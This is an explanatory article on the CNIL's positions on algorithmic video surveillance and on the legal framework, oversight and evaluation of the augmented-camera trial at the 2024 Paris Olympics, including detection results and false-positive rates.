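# The CNIL and algorithmic video surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics

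## What augmented cameras do and the conditions the CNIL set in 2022

Algorithmic video surveillance is the use of software to analyse surveillance images automatically and in real time for security purposes. In July 2022, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published a position concluding that the police could not lawfully use cameras with such software without a specific law. A law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games then allowed the practice in public places, as a temporary experiment confined to large events. Critics and the press call it "VSA" (*vidéosurveillance algorithmique*), while the term in French law is algorithmic processing of "video protection" images. The CNIL's own term, "augmented camera", is broader and covers any camera whose images are analysed by software continuously and in real time, whether it belongs to a police force, a metro operator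 or a shop.

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is an independent public body that dates from the data protection act of 6 January 1978. Article 8 of the act charges it with ensuring that those who process personal data do so lawfully (quoted in a complaint by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, 2024). Its opinions on bills and decrees do not bind the government. It inspects organisations after complaints or reports, and on priority topics it chooses each year, which included augmented cameras in 2023 (Vie-publique.fr, *Contrôles de la CNIL sur les caméras augmentées*, 2023). It can issue a formal notice ordering an organisation to comply, and it can impose fines, though not on the State. The CNIL's 2022 position is guidance, one of the "soft law" tools its president mentions (Denis, in *Réponses de Marie-Laure Denis au questionnaire*). It explains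 how the CNIL interprets existing rules, and so what its inspectors are likely to accept.

### From camera to alert

Without analysis software, video from a town's street camera goes to a recorder and to a wall of screens in a control room, where someone may or may not be watching. AN2V (2022), the trade association of the French video surveillance industry, reported that a single agent has 50 to 100 cameras to monitor and admitted that nobody watches the footage from a great many of them. The CNCDH's *Avis Surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion of the national human rights commission, also says that cameras now produce far more images than people can view, and that promoters of the software present it as the remedy.

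An augmented camera also sends a copy of its video stream to software, which picks out shapes in each frame (a person, a van, a suitcase), follows them from one frame to the next, and compares the result with a rule someone set in advance, such as a suitcase standing alone for some minutes. When the rule matches, the software alerts the operator by bringing that camera's view to the front of the screen. The operator looks, and either dismisses the alert or decides what to do. AN2V compared this to the remote monitoring of alarms: if the software reports a gun and the operator sees none, the view disappears and nothing follows. It wrote that the CNIL's consultation concerned an "augmented video operator" at least as much as an augmented camera. According to the CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for*, the Olympic experiment works the same way, with authorised agents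 checking each alert before anyone acts on it. CNPEN (2022), the national digital ethics committee, advised against calling technical devices "intelligent" or "augmented" because it wanted precise terms that do not make machines sound human.

Augmented cameras can do this without identifying anyone. To report an abandoned suitcase, the software has to tell a person from a bag, but it does not have to know who the person is. Biometric identification measures a face, a gait or some other bodily trait and matches the measurements to a particular individual. The CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables*, a legal annex of November 2024, puts facial recognition and similar systems outside the category of augmented cameras, under separate provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Some uses fall between detecting a bag and recognising a face. Software can sort people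 by age, gender or the colour of their clothes without identifying them, and whether following a body through a crowd counts as biometric processing became disputed under the 2023 law.

Software that identifies nobody can still process personal data, and the industry and the CNIL disagreed early on about where to draw the line. AN2V proposed five classes of video analysis and wanted the CNIL's text to cover only the fifth, software that records some property of a person, such as clothing or gait. The first three covered subjects such as smoke, river levels, stray animals and traffic offences. AN2V labelled the fourth as free of personal data, although it included the detection of intruders, runners and people carrying weapons. That label is hard to defend because software that detects a running man has analysed his image, even if a river gauge may well process nothing personal. The CNIL's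 general rule is that augmented cameras capture and analyse personal data.

### Why analysis changes the nature of filming

The CNIL consulted the public on a draft of its position from 14 January to 11 March 2022 and published the final text that July as *Caméras dites « intelligentes » ou « augmentées » dans les espaces publics*. The CNIL starts from the premise that automated processing changes "the nature and the scope" of video. An augmented camera continuously extracts information about everyone who walks through a scene, whereas an ordinary camera only records it.

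AN2V rejected this, as did ACN (2022), an alliance of more than 90 French companies in cybersecurity, digital identity and AI. Both said, in nearly the same words, that the video stays the same and only its use changes. They thereby concede most of the CNIL's argument, because data protection law regulates what people do with data. The industry's own figures also support the CNIL. If one agent has a hundred screens to watch, most passers-by go unobserved, however many cameras film them. Software removes this unplanned protection, which the law had never needed to provide.

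The CNIL kept the claim in its final text and explained the fear behind it. According to *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, a commentary on AI-Regulation.com, the CNIL feared that analysis on this scale could make intrusive technology commonplace and lead to generalised surveillance of the population. It asked for a case-by-case assessment of augmented cameras because the risk depends on the place, who passes through it and what the owner does with the output. For example, targeted advertising in a place popular with minors carries risks that an anonymous count does not.

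One concern in the draft was "versatility", meaning how easily an owner can use the same equipment for a new purpose. ACN took offence at the word, which in French suggests fickleness, and AN2V replied that a program for counting people cannot estimate their ages unless someone deliberately equips it to. That is true, but an update may be enough to do so. The CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024) reports that the publisher of BriefCam, a video analysis program that some interior ministry services used on recorded footage, added facial recognition in an update, which gave the function to services that had no right to use it.

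### Purpose, necessity and proportionality

Anyone who wants to deploy an augmented camera must first meet the ordinary requirements of data protection law. The purpose must be specific, explicit and legitimate; "security" in general would be too vague to test the deployment against. The deployment must also be necessary for that purpose, so the CNIL asks whether a less intrusive means exists and whether the system performs well enough to be useful. Accuracy is therefore a legal matter, since software that misses what it is meant to detect cannot be necessary. Finally, the deployment must be proportionate, which means weighing the data involved, the conditions of use and the safeguards against the effect on the people filmed. The CNIL looks for safeguards such as near-immediate deletion of source images and outputs that are anonymous from the start. The owner must also tell the public that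 the cameras are augmented, because people have no other way of knowing.

ACN accepted the tests but complained that nobody could know in advance how to pass them, and AN2V asked for numerical criteria. They had a point, since a company wants to know what counts as necessary before it spends money designing a product. The CNIL's 2024 annex still gives factors to weigh but no thresholds. The CNIL seems to have answered the industry better on another matter. ACN had asked it to justify the draft's list of systems that could not in principle rely on "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing data. The annex, which covers cameras in the street and in some places open to the public, has no such list, and the CNIL writes there that it neither excludes nor favours any legal ground on principle.

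A July 2025 decision shows that a system with an unobjectionable aim can still fail the tests. Some tobacconists had installed cameras that estimate a customer's age and show the seller a red or green light. According to ActuIA's *The CNIL opposes the use of smart cameras to estimate customers' age*, the CNIL objected that the cameras only estimate age and can be wrong. The seller, however, needs to know whether the customer is of legal age. Lewis Silkin's legal commentary *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025) adds the ground that customers had no real chance to object, because they had to submit to facial analysis to buy anything age-restricted.

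### The right to object

Much of the 2022 position depends on that last ground. Article 21 of the GDPR gives people a right to object to certain processing of their data, and the CNIL insists that they must be able to exercise it effectively and at any time. People cannot do so in a street, because the camera films whoever enters its field of view. It cannot skip a person who objected beforehand, and it does not stop when that person walks past. Exercising the right would also sometimes defeat the purpose of the filming, for example if shoplifters could opt out of theft detection.

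AN2V answered that the right to object is not automatic, since an organisation may refuse an objection if it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds, and that the security of people and property is such a ground. This reading of article 21 is fair but incomplete, because the exception applies only when someone has objected and the organisation has weighed the objection. An organisation cannot do this if its cameras cannot tell objectors from anyone else, so AN2V in effect treated the power to refuse particular objections as permission not to receive any.

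AN2V also asked the CNIL for examples of ways to object that would be acceptable in practice. The 2024 annex gives none but leaves open the possibility that they exist. An owner who can show an effective and acceptable way to object does not need a special legal text for this reason.

Other users of augmented cameras need a legal text to set aside the right to object. Article 23 of the GDPR lets a state restrict this right by such a text, and the CNIL requires one of at least regulatory rank, such as a decree. The text must justify the processing, explain why the right must be set aside, and give the people filmed safeguards in exchange. The CNIL has since accepted that a local authority may adopt the text itself, within its statutory powers. This loosens the requirement considerably for matters like managing traffic, but not for policing, where the obstacle is constitutional.

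### Counting passengers in a metro

Suppose a metro operator wants to tell travellers which trains are least crowded. Cameras film the passengers, software counts them, and a screen shows the result. Passengers cannot realistically opt out of being counted. The purpose is specific and harmless, but the operator still has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and must delete the images immediately, keeping the counts.

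Yet the operator may go ahead without a new law or decree, because European and French law already contain an exemption for statistics. The CNIL requires that the processing produce only aggregated, anonymous results and that it have no directly operational purpose. The figures may inform later decisions, but the system may not be designed to trigger immediate ones. The operator can then set aside the right to object if the count serves a task in the public interest or, failing that, if objections would make the statistics unreliable or impossible to produce. Another possible ground is that the means of objecting would intrude more than the count does, for example if the system had to recognise objectors in order to leave them out. ActuIA reported that the CNIL used this metro example in 2022 when it announced that such systems could already operate.

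If the operator uses the same count to send staff to a platform as it fills, the purpose becomes operational and the exemption no longer applies, even though the software, the images and the anonymous number are unchanged. AN2V fought hard against this distinction, arguing that a live count gives the operator time to respond, while a count reserved for later analysis reveals the crush too late. The complaint has force, since the filming is equally intrusive for the passenger in both cases. The CNIL's distinction does protect the separation between the count and the people counted, who are still on the platform when someone acts on a live count. Excessive crowd density later became one of the eight events that the Olympic rules allowed software to detect.

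### Detecting suspicious behaviour for the police

Suppose a town's police want software to flag suspicious behaviour in a street, such as a man lingering beside one parked car after another. Preventing theft is a legitimate purpose. The town already has cameras there, which the prefect authorised under the Internal Security Code, the statute governing video protection. The town might assume that this authorisation also covers the software.

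In the CNIL's view, the code's video surveillance provisions do not cover augmented cameras, because Parliament wrote them for cameras that film and people who watch. As Conerardy and Estanol (2024) note in *Intelligence artificielle et vidéosurveillance*, the code does not forbid augmented cameras either. The prohibition comes from Article 34 of the Constitution, which reserves to Parliament the rules on the fundamental guarantees that citizens enjoy in exercising their public liberties. The CNIL places police uses in this domain, above all software that detects offences so that authorities can pursue them, so neither a town council nor a minister can authorise them. This also applies to minor offences, such as when a local authority wants its street cameras to detect illegal dumping, an example the CNIL itself gives.

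The industry's main reply was that the software makes no decisions. ACN objected to the draft's statement that it could lead police to "presume" an offence, since an algorithm cannot presume anything in the legal sense and a human confirms or rejects every alert. ACN is right about the wording, but this does not answer the constitutional argument, because the software analyses everyone in the street before a human looks at anyone, and that analysis draws an officer's attention to a particular person. ACN also proposed exempting a list of traffic offences, for which the software would only help an agent decide whether to intervene. In its December 2024 statement, however, the CNIL still counted the automated detection of illegal parking and wrong-way driving among the uses that are in principle forbidden. Investigators may run analysis software on recorded footage under the Code of Criminal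 Procedure, but the 2022 position concerned live images.

ACN thought the CNIL contradicted itself by recommending that each system be judged on its own merits and then requiring a legal text for most of them. AN2V said more bluntly that the CNIL treated whatever the law does not authorise as forbidden. It preferred the more flexible guidelines on video devices from the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, though these also include a warning that smart tools raise the risk of secondary use and abuse. There is less contradiction than ACN thought, because each case has to be examined to find out whether it needs a statute, a decree or nothing. But the companies described the practical outcome correctly, since the CNIL's position in 2022 was that police could not use these systems until Parliament acted.

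*Caméras intelligentes* (2022), by the think tank Renaissance Numérique, disputed the CNIL's conclusion that augmented cameras needed a specific law. It argued that the GDPR, the 1978 act and the case law on proportionality already covered these cameras, and that the CNIL had the power to apply those rules but lacked money, specialists and political backing. A special law would open "a new breach" in the protections of the rule of law and let the government get round the regulator. The CNIL still demanded a statute, adding that only a specific law could "possibly" find such uses legitimate, after democratic debate. That caution does not fully answer the objection, because a regulator that declares a practice unlawful for lack of a law also tells the government what to ask Parliament for. By April 2023, a report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, described the absence of legal provisions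 on augmented cameras as a regrettable gap that Parliament had to fill.

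## The CNIL's opinions and the rules of the 2023 Olympic Games law

The government had its own reasons for wanting a law and had begun work on one before the CNIL published its position asking for a statute in July 2022. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux, traces the idea to talks between late 2020 and summer 2021 that involved the CNIL's president. Officials first planned to put the measure in an internal security bill, in a clause that already excluded facial recognition. Security failures followed at the Champions League final at the Stade de France on 28 May 2022, and *La sécurité et l’intelligence artificielle* (Loukili, 2024) also links them to the Olympic measure. By 10 June, the government's delegate for major sporting events had recommended a legal framework for algorithms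 that count people and detect abnormal situations.

The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, received the Olympic bill on 22 November 2022. The government then amended the text three times, the last time on 8 December, according to the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2022). The CNIL adopted its opinion, deliberation 2022-118, the same day. The bill went to Parliament on 22 December and passed on 12 April 2023, according to Vie publique's *Loi du 19 mai 2023 relative aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2023).

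### The CNIL's opinion on the bill

The CNIL was broadly satisfied with the safeguards but uneasy about deploying the software. In a passage the evaluation committee quotes, it warned that the software could lead to a massive collection of personal data and allow automated surveillance in real time. It called even an experimental deployment "a turning point" because such a trial would help define the role of these technologies, and of AI more generally.

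The CNIL found that the bill contained guarantees limiting the risks to data and privacy. MLex (2023), a regulatory news service, noted that these were in line with the CNIL's July recommendations, which called for a specific law, a precise purpose and safeguards. The bill confined the software to a trial period and to events at serious risk, and did not let the police identify people by their physical features. The CNIL had also written in July that deployment must not result from "an addition of local initiatives", and the bill allowed only the State to develop or buy the software. The Conseil d'État justified that choice by the stakes of a first trial of AI in maintaining order, so the CNIL was not solely responsible for it.

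The CNIL did not get everything it wanted. According to Vie publique's *Sécurité des JO 2024 de Paris* (2023), it welcomed the fact that the government had taken up some of its remarks, but kept reservations about some of the bill's measures because of possible infringements of individual liberties. (The bill also covered body scanners and genetic tests for doping.)

The final law includes several technical safeguards that the Conseil d'État asked for: care in choosing training data, an automatic record of detected events, a way to stop the software immediately and a test before use. The Conseil d'État also supplied the "principle of human primacy", which allows the software to run only under its users' supervision. Parliament set a shorter duration than the 18 months the Conseil d'État favoured, at 15 months by the evaluation committee's count.

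### What article 10 allows and forbids

Article 7 of the bill became article 10 of the *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023). It allowed the software until 31 March 2025, only to secure sporting, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances particularly expose them to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The article covers a football match or a concert as well as the Games, but does not list political demonstrations. The CNIL told the public that the systems could not be used after the end date without a new law.

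The software could analyse images from drones and existing video protection cameras at and around the venue, in public transport vehicles and stations, and on the roads leading there. The services that could act on its alerts were the national police and gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the internal security services of the SNCF (the national railway) and the RATP (the Paris transport operator). The SNCF alone has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, which suggests why the government wanted the software. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, rejected that reasoning as "technosolutionism" in *Médaille d’or de la surveillance, pour la France ?* (2024).

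Article 10 forbids biometric identification, the processing of biometric data and facial recognition techniques. It also forbids automatically linking the software with other personal data files, so software that detects an intruder cannot check him against a list of wanted people. The software may only produce alerts for the types of event it is programmed to detect, and an alert cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual or a prosecution.

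The evaluation committee accepted that police may incidentally take measures against offenders following an alert, provided that the purpose remains people's physical safety. It read the words "in real time" as ruling out the use of the software to search for offenders afterwards.

Despite these limits, 38 organisations warned deputies in ARTICLE 19's *Civil society public letter on the proposed French law* (2023) that France would become the first EU member state to explicitly legalise algorithmic video surveillance.

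### The decree and its eight events

Parliament left it to the government to decide what the software could look for, after consulting the CNIL on a draft decree. The decree of 28 August 2023 lists eight events:

- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of traffic;
- a person or vehicle entering or standing in a forbidden or sensitive zone;
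- a person on the ground after a fall;
- crowd movements;
- excessive density of people;
- outbreaks of fire.

The evaluation committee reports that the list came from a national risk analysis by the Olympic intelligence centre and 25 public and private bodies. Lone gunmen, suspect bags that hold up the flow of spectators, intrusions and crushes ranked among the most critical risks. The list is fairly narrow and leaves out "suspicious behaviour", the use that had worried the CNIL most in 2022. The software is allowed to report an abandoned bag but not to look for its owner.

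The decree also deals with the right to object by excluding it, the method the CNIL had described in 2022. Someone crossing the square in front of a stadium could not refuse the analysis, but kept their rights of access, rectification, erasure and restriction. The safeguards offered in exchange include a closed list of the kinds of agents who may see alerts, compulsory training for them, and logs of every consultation, which the services keep for twelve months.

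### One authorisation, from the decree to the control room

Suppose the RATP wants to use the software in the metro stations around a Paris concert hall on the night of a large concert. The decree has already authorised this kind of processing in general, and comes with an impact assessment of the expected benefits and risks. But the RATP cannot choose its own software. The State launched a national tender in August 2023, with three geographical lots and one for public transport, and notified the winners in December. Every bidder had to offer detection of intrusions, crowd movements and abnormal density, while detection of weapons, abandoned objects, falls and fires was optional. Wintics came first for both the Paris region and transport, so the RATP would use Wintics's software.

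The tender made the experiment narrower than the law allowed. According to the evaluation committee, the State excluded software that keeps learning while in use, and gave up drones because the technology was not mature enough. The law does allow the State to train software on a sample of real images for up to twelve months, under a paragraph that the bill's rapporteur reworded in *Amendement n° CL506* (Vuilletet, 2023). The State must destroy those images when the experiment ends.

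Before any service receives the software, the supplier must document it, and the State must test it in realistic conditions and publish a certificate of conformity. The training data must be relevant, adequate and representative. La Quadrature du Net's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023) treats selecting and labelling such data as political choices. Certification does not remove these choices, since someone still has to decide what counts as a "crowd movement".

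Next, technicians calibrate the software on the RATP's own cameras, supervised by an interior ministry agent. Calibration does not need the prefect's authorisation, although it uses images of real passengers. The services usually wrote an impact assessment when calibration lasted more than a week, but they did not send it to the CNIL because the decree did not require them to.

For the concert itself, the RATP must send the CNIL a commitment to comply with the rules and an updated impact assessment. It then needs an order from the prefect of police in Paris, or elsewhere from the prefect, the State's representative in the *département*. The prefect may grant it only if the use is proportionate. The order must name the event, the area and the service responsible, give reasons, and set a duration of at most one month. The prefect can renew it if the conditions are still met. The prefect must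 publish the order, although in 2024 some were published late.

The RATP must also inform passengers in advance, unless circumstances prevent it or doing so would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. The interior ministry runs a general information campaign in any case. The signs use the CNIL's term, "augmented camera", which the evaluation committee disliked because people might think it implies progress.

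When the software detects too many people on a platform, it sends an alert. An agent with the necessary clearance and training looks at the image and either dismisses the alert or calls for a response, such as sending staff. The RATP records what happened next in a register. It reports to the prefect every week, and the prefect informs the CNIL at least every three months.

### Where the CNIL could act and where it could only advise

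The CNIL was involved at almost every stage of this procedure, but its role was mostly advisory until the software was in use. It gave opinions on the bill, the decree and the rules for evaluating the experiment, and its president chose two members of the evaluation committee.

Opposition deputies tried to strengthen the CNIL's role. Regol, Iordanoff and Lucas (2023), in *Amendement n° CL364*, proposed adding the word *conforme*, which would have obliged the government to follow the CNIL's opinion on the decree. They argued that the authorities could otherwise ignore it. When that failed, Iordanoff, Regol and colleagues (2023), in *Amendement n° 608*, proposed allowing the CNIL's president or any three of its members to go to the Conseil d'État if the government disregarded the opinion. Belluco, Regol and colleagues (2023), in *Amendement n° 228*, proposed that the CNIL also give an opinion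 on each authorisation. Deputies rejected both n° 608 and n° 228. Another amendment tabled at the Assemblée nationale would have required the CNIL's opinion on the updated impact assessment, which the CNIL only receives under the law.

Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Amendement n° CL71* that the CNIL see the complete source code before giving its opinion on the decree. Deputies rejected this too, and it would not have worked with the government's timetable, because the State chose the software months after issuing the decree. But the amendment identified a real weakness, since the CNIL had to judge the rules without knowing which software they would apply to.

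A binding opinion would have had its own drawback, because the CNIL would have shared responsibility for rules that it later had to police. Its position was already awkward, since paragraph VI of article 10 has it support the software's developers and paragraph X has it check that everyone applies the article. For those checks it has the same powers as in its other inspections. It therefore had more power over deployments than over the decree, on which it could only advise. La Quadrature du Net (2024) relied on paragraph X in its complaint to the CNIL that July.

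### The Conseil constitutionnel's decision

Left-wing deputies referred the law to the Conseil constitutionnel, which rules on whether laws comply with the Constitution. They argued that the experiment had no reason to run until March 2025 when the Games ended in September 2024, that Parliament itself should have defined the events to be detected, and that the safeguards were too weak.

In its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), the Conseil constitutionnel began with the question that had divided the CNIL and the industry in 2022. It agreed with the industry that the software does not change how cameras collect images. But it shared the CNIL's view on the point that mattered legally, finding that systematic, automated analysis considerably increases the number and precision of the details that can be extracted from those images. Such systems therefore need particular safeguards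 for privacy.

The judges found the safeguards sufficient. Preventing breaches of public order is a constitutional objective, and the law allows algorithmic surveillance only at events that pose particular risks to people, not where only property is at risk. A prefect must justify each use, and anyone affected can ask an administrative judge to suspend it urgently. Parliament could leave the list of situations the software would detect to a decree, as long as the government, subject to court review, ensured that each could indicate a serious danger. The judges also accepted the end date, since the experiment had never been only for the Games.

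The Conseil constitutionnel attached one reservation to article 10, a binding interpretation on which the article's constitutionality depends. Article 10 says that the prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation once the conditions for it no longer hold. Under the reservation, the prefect must end it immediately. If a match is cancelled, for example, the prefect cannot leave the software running for the rest of the month. The change is useful but small, because it still depends on the prefect noticing that the conditions have lapsed, or on someone outside the administration knowing about the authorisation in time to challenge it.

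The Conseil constitutionnel approved algorithmic video surveillance only as an experiment. It wrote that before making the system permanent, Parliament would have to draw conclusions from the evaluation and weigh the software's effectiveness against its intrusion on privacy. The Conseil could then examine the question again.

### Is analysing a body biometric processing?

The most serious objection to article 10 is that it both forbids and authorises biometric processing. La Quadrature du Net and other groups argued that analysing bodies and behaviour is itself biometric. Five associations, including the LDH, also contested the article before the Conseil constitutionnel in a submission by the digital liberties coalition OLN (2023). The deputies similarly argued in their referral that some events could not be detected without biometric data.

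The critics argue that the software uses physical and behavioural traits to single out a person, whether or not anyone learns the person's name. To report a fall, it has to separate a body from the background and register its posture. To report someone walking against the flow, it has to follow that person from frame to frame without confusing them with others nearby.

Under the CNIL's definition, biometric identification requires the software to recognise a particular individual. The Conseil constitutionnel used a similar definition, under which biometric data are physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. Three months before the decree was issued, it told the government to make sure that every event listed there could be detected without such data. It did not rule on whether the software used such data. The Conseil does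 not review statutes against treaties, so its decision does not settle how the GDPR applies.

Under this definition, the objection fails for most of the list. Detecting a fire does not involve analysing anyone's body, and counting the people on a platform does not identify any of them. To detect a fall or a person walking the wrong way, the software only has to tell one shape apart from others for a few seconds. If that were unique identification, almost any software that tracks people on video would be biometric, and the law's distinction would disappear. The police can stop a man whom the software has singled out without knowing his name, and critics can argue that the distinction should disappear for this reason. It is a good reason to regulate the software strictly, but it does not make the man's posture biometric data in the legal sense.

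The critics have a stronger case when software tries to find the same person again. Before the law, the SNCF and the RATP had joined Prevent, a European project to find the owner of an abandoned bag by looking for someone with similar clothes and a similar general shape. The evaluation committee describes this as *identifying* a person without biometric data. Yet a person's general shape is a physical characteristic, and the search is meant to pick one individual out of a station. The operators cancelled their 2024 tests, partly because the law did not provide for such searches. The short list of permitted functions therefore does more to keep the experiment away from biometrics than any natural boundary between body data and biometric data. Adding functions to that list could introduce biometric processing even without facial recognition.

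The committee called the biometric issue "a question of principle". But in its chapter on liberties, it concluded that the experiment, as it stood, did not violate civil liberties in its design or its use.

### The CNCDH's warning about human control

On 20 June 2024, a few weeks before the Games, the national human rights commission (CNCDH) unanimously adopted an opinion on the subject. In the accompanying press release, *Surveillance vidéo de l’espace public* (2024), it noted that its president had already told members of Parliament of his deep concerns.

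The CNCDH also criticised the reliance on a human to check the alerts, a safeguard that the CNIL, the Conseil d'État and the Conseil constitutionnel had all relied on. It pointed to automation bias, people's tendency to follow what a computer program recommends. An agent who receives alerts all evening may end up acting on them without questioning them. The commission did not show that this had happened, and in June 2024 there was little experience to go on. But the rules offer no obvious protection against it. The training that the decree requires covers data protection and how to operate the software. The commission asked the authorities to consider how to guarantee the agent's independence.

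## How the cameras were used, inspected and evaluated

The software's first live use was at a Black Eyed Peas concert on 19 April 2024, two months before the CNCDH's warning. By the end of December, four bodies had used it at 33 events: the Paris police prefecture at 14, the RATP at eight, the SNCF at seven and the town of Cannes at four. At its largest, the experiment covered about 70 places and 800 cameras, according to the evaluation committee.

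### Four users and one main supplier

The two transport operators each ran the software on up to 300 of their existing fixed cameras at a time. The RATP changed its selection every two or three days to follow the sporting programme, so it used 830 different cameras over the Olympics, but the committee's total counts only 300 of them. The police prefecture mostly put up temporary cameras. Its largest test involved about 190 cameras, but it had fewer than ten at most Olympic venues. It also used the software at the Roland-Garros tennis tournament and, after the Games, at football matches.

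Cannes was the only local authority to take part. It connected 17 of its 997 cameras for the film festival in May, and again in the autumn and winter for a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market. Most of the town's cameras swivel, which makes them unsuitable, because technicians draw the detection zones on a fixed image.

Dumortier (2026) recalls in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that the experiment held the attention of all the media before the Games. Yet the committee found the software less useful at the Games than at ordinary concerts and matches. Users had only about four months to prepare, and the prefecture did not want to change proven working methods just before the largest event it had ever policed. It relied instead on an exceptional number of personnel.

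By 6 January 2025, the State had committed about €886,000 under the national contract: €385,000 for the RATP, €238,000 for the SNCF, €222,000 for the prefecture and €41,000 for Cannes. The RATP, the SNCF and Cannes had to reimburse their shares. The total excludes the servers the RATP bought itself and the work of about twenty people the prefecture assigned to prepare the project.

Nearly all the evidence concerns software from one company, Wintics. In the Paris region and in public transport, users could call on another supplier only if Wintics declined a job, which it never did. The State had tried to avoid this by barring any company from first place in more than one geographical lot. But outside the Paris region only Cannes took part, using software from Videtics, and nobody used the product of the third winner, Chapsvision. The results therefore show much more about how Wintics's software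 performed in and around Paris in 2024 than about the technology in general.

### The CNIL as adviser and inspector

In 2023, well before any cameras were connected, the CNIL ran a support desk for eleven suppliers, helped the interior ministry and the future users, and published questions and answers for the public. According to the evaluation committee, CNIL staff also discussed the criteria the national testing laboratory used to compare the competing products, and worked with the users on the design and wording of the public notices.

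The CNIL made the experiment an inspection priority for 2024 and inspected all the users and several suppliers. In a statement on 5 December 2024, it distinguished these inspections from those concerning BriefCam, a program for analysing recorded footage. The formal notices it announced that day to the interior ministry and six municipalities resulted from the BriefCam inspections. The evaluation committee cites no results from the inspections of the Olympic deployments. It based its finding that the users complied with the law on its own visits and interviews and on documents from the users.

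The CNIL was therefore inspecting organisations it had advised, which can be a problem. For example, the prefecture points out that the CNIL had approved the posters' content beforehand, so an inspector who found them inadequate would have been criticising the CNIL's own work. The CNIL's general answer, given at a hearing before the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, is that it aims for "balanced" regulation, between supporting organisations and inspecting their practices. Timing also offers some protection, since the plan that Vie-publique.fr described in March 2023 had a support phase and an inspection phase.

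The CNIL's aim does not remove the conflict between advising and enforcing, but the conflict seems limited, and there was a good case for giving advice here. The software ran for a few days or weeks at a time, so a sanction would usually have come after the event was over. The CNIL also cannot fine the State, which includes the police prefecture. In any case, the criticism of the posters came from the evaluation committee.

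### How the committee worked

The committee had an independent chair, thirteen independent members and ten representatives of the services concerned. The independent members included four members of Parliament, academics, lawyers and a mayor. The services included the police, the RATP and the SNCF, so some users of the software sat on the committee that was judging their use of it. Both groups approved the findings on technical performance, but only the independent members gave an opinion on how well the users had informed the public.

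Members of the evaluation committee watched the software in use in control rooms and questioned agents, suppliers and critics such as La Quadrature du Net. They had less control over the figures, because each user chose its own indicators and supplied its own counts. The committee settled its evaluation protocol on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony. The prefecture did not tell the committee in time about some Olympic sites. It kept no performance statistics during the Olympics, saying the police were not yet familiar enough with the software, but did keep them for the Paralympics.

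### What the software detected

A false positive is an alert for an event that did not occur. The committee's main counts are as follows:

| Event | User and period | Alerts | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Intrusion | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| Wrong-way movement | Prefecture, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Crowd density | Prefecture, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
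| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Crowd density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 |
| Crowd movement | Prefecture, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 (62%) |
| Fire | Prefecture, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) |

The software did best at detecting people in forbidden zones or going the wrong way. Many of the errors on intrusion occurred because a camera flattens the scene, so the head and shoulders of someone standing on a platform can appear to be over the track. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing and canoeing site, moving branches, animals and insects also set off alerts. Many correct alerts were useless because the people in the forbidden zone were maintenance staff.

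The SNCF also reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts, counting all types together, were correct. This does not fit its other figures, because it would require at least 685 correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics alone, and the SNCF counted 660 over all six events. The raw counts in the table are probably more reliable than the percentage, but they also come from the SNCF.

The transport operators most wanted to detect abandoned objects. The SNCF has to set up a security perimeter around about 14,000 of them a year. Of the software's 270 alerts at the SNCF, 62% were false positives, set off by station furniture, puddles, reflections or bags whose owners were nearby. This figure doesn't measure how many abandoned bags the software missed. Another 30% of the alerts were for buckets, brooms and other cleaning equipment, which the SNCF counted as technically correct. Only about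 8%, or 21 alerts, were worth an agent's attention.

The software also missed some abandoned luggage. If a stranger stopped next to an abandoned suitcase, the software could treat him as its owner because it does not recognise individuals. It worked best when the space around the object was empty, which is unusual in a busy station.

Only Cannes tested the detection of weapons. At the film festival, Videtics's software wrongly flagged people who were stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, and missed some of the police officers' guns. At the later Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it detected soldiers' rifles and a toy gun, but still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

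The committee judged the results for fires and fallen people very unsatisfactory. Both products mistook vehicle lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset for fires. During the calibration phase, the prefecture gave up on detecting falls because the software confused people with any object of similar size. In Cannes, the software once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground.

At the festival, the software produced 37,194 alerts in thirteen days, or about two a minute, day and night. One municipal police officer per shift was on duty to handle them. The officers dealt with 25,639 alerts, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene. Results improved at the later events, partly because the town raised the alert thresholds.

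### Why nobody could count the missed events

To count the events the software missed, people have to watch the same video streams throughout and compare what they see with the alerts, which is the work the software is supposed to spare them. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on samples, but only some users did them, and only occasionally.

The SNCF compared its incident records with the software's alerts and found no missed event on the cameras and dates concerned, but incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported. After difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, the SNCF also checked whether the software should have reported overcrowding, and concluded that none of the cameras set to detect it could have captured any. The prefecture made no such checks until the committee asked about Vaires-sur-Marne, where the software had reported two police patrols in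 the forbidden zone. Only those two had been there, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

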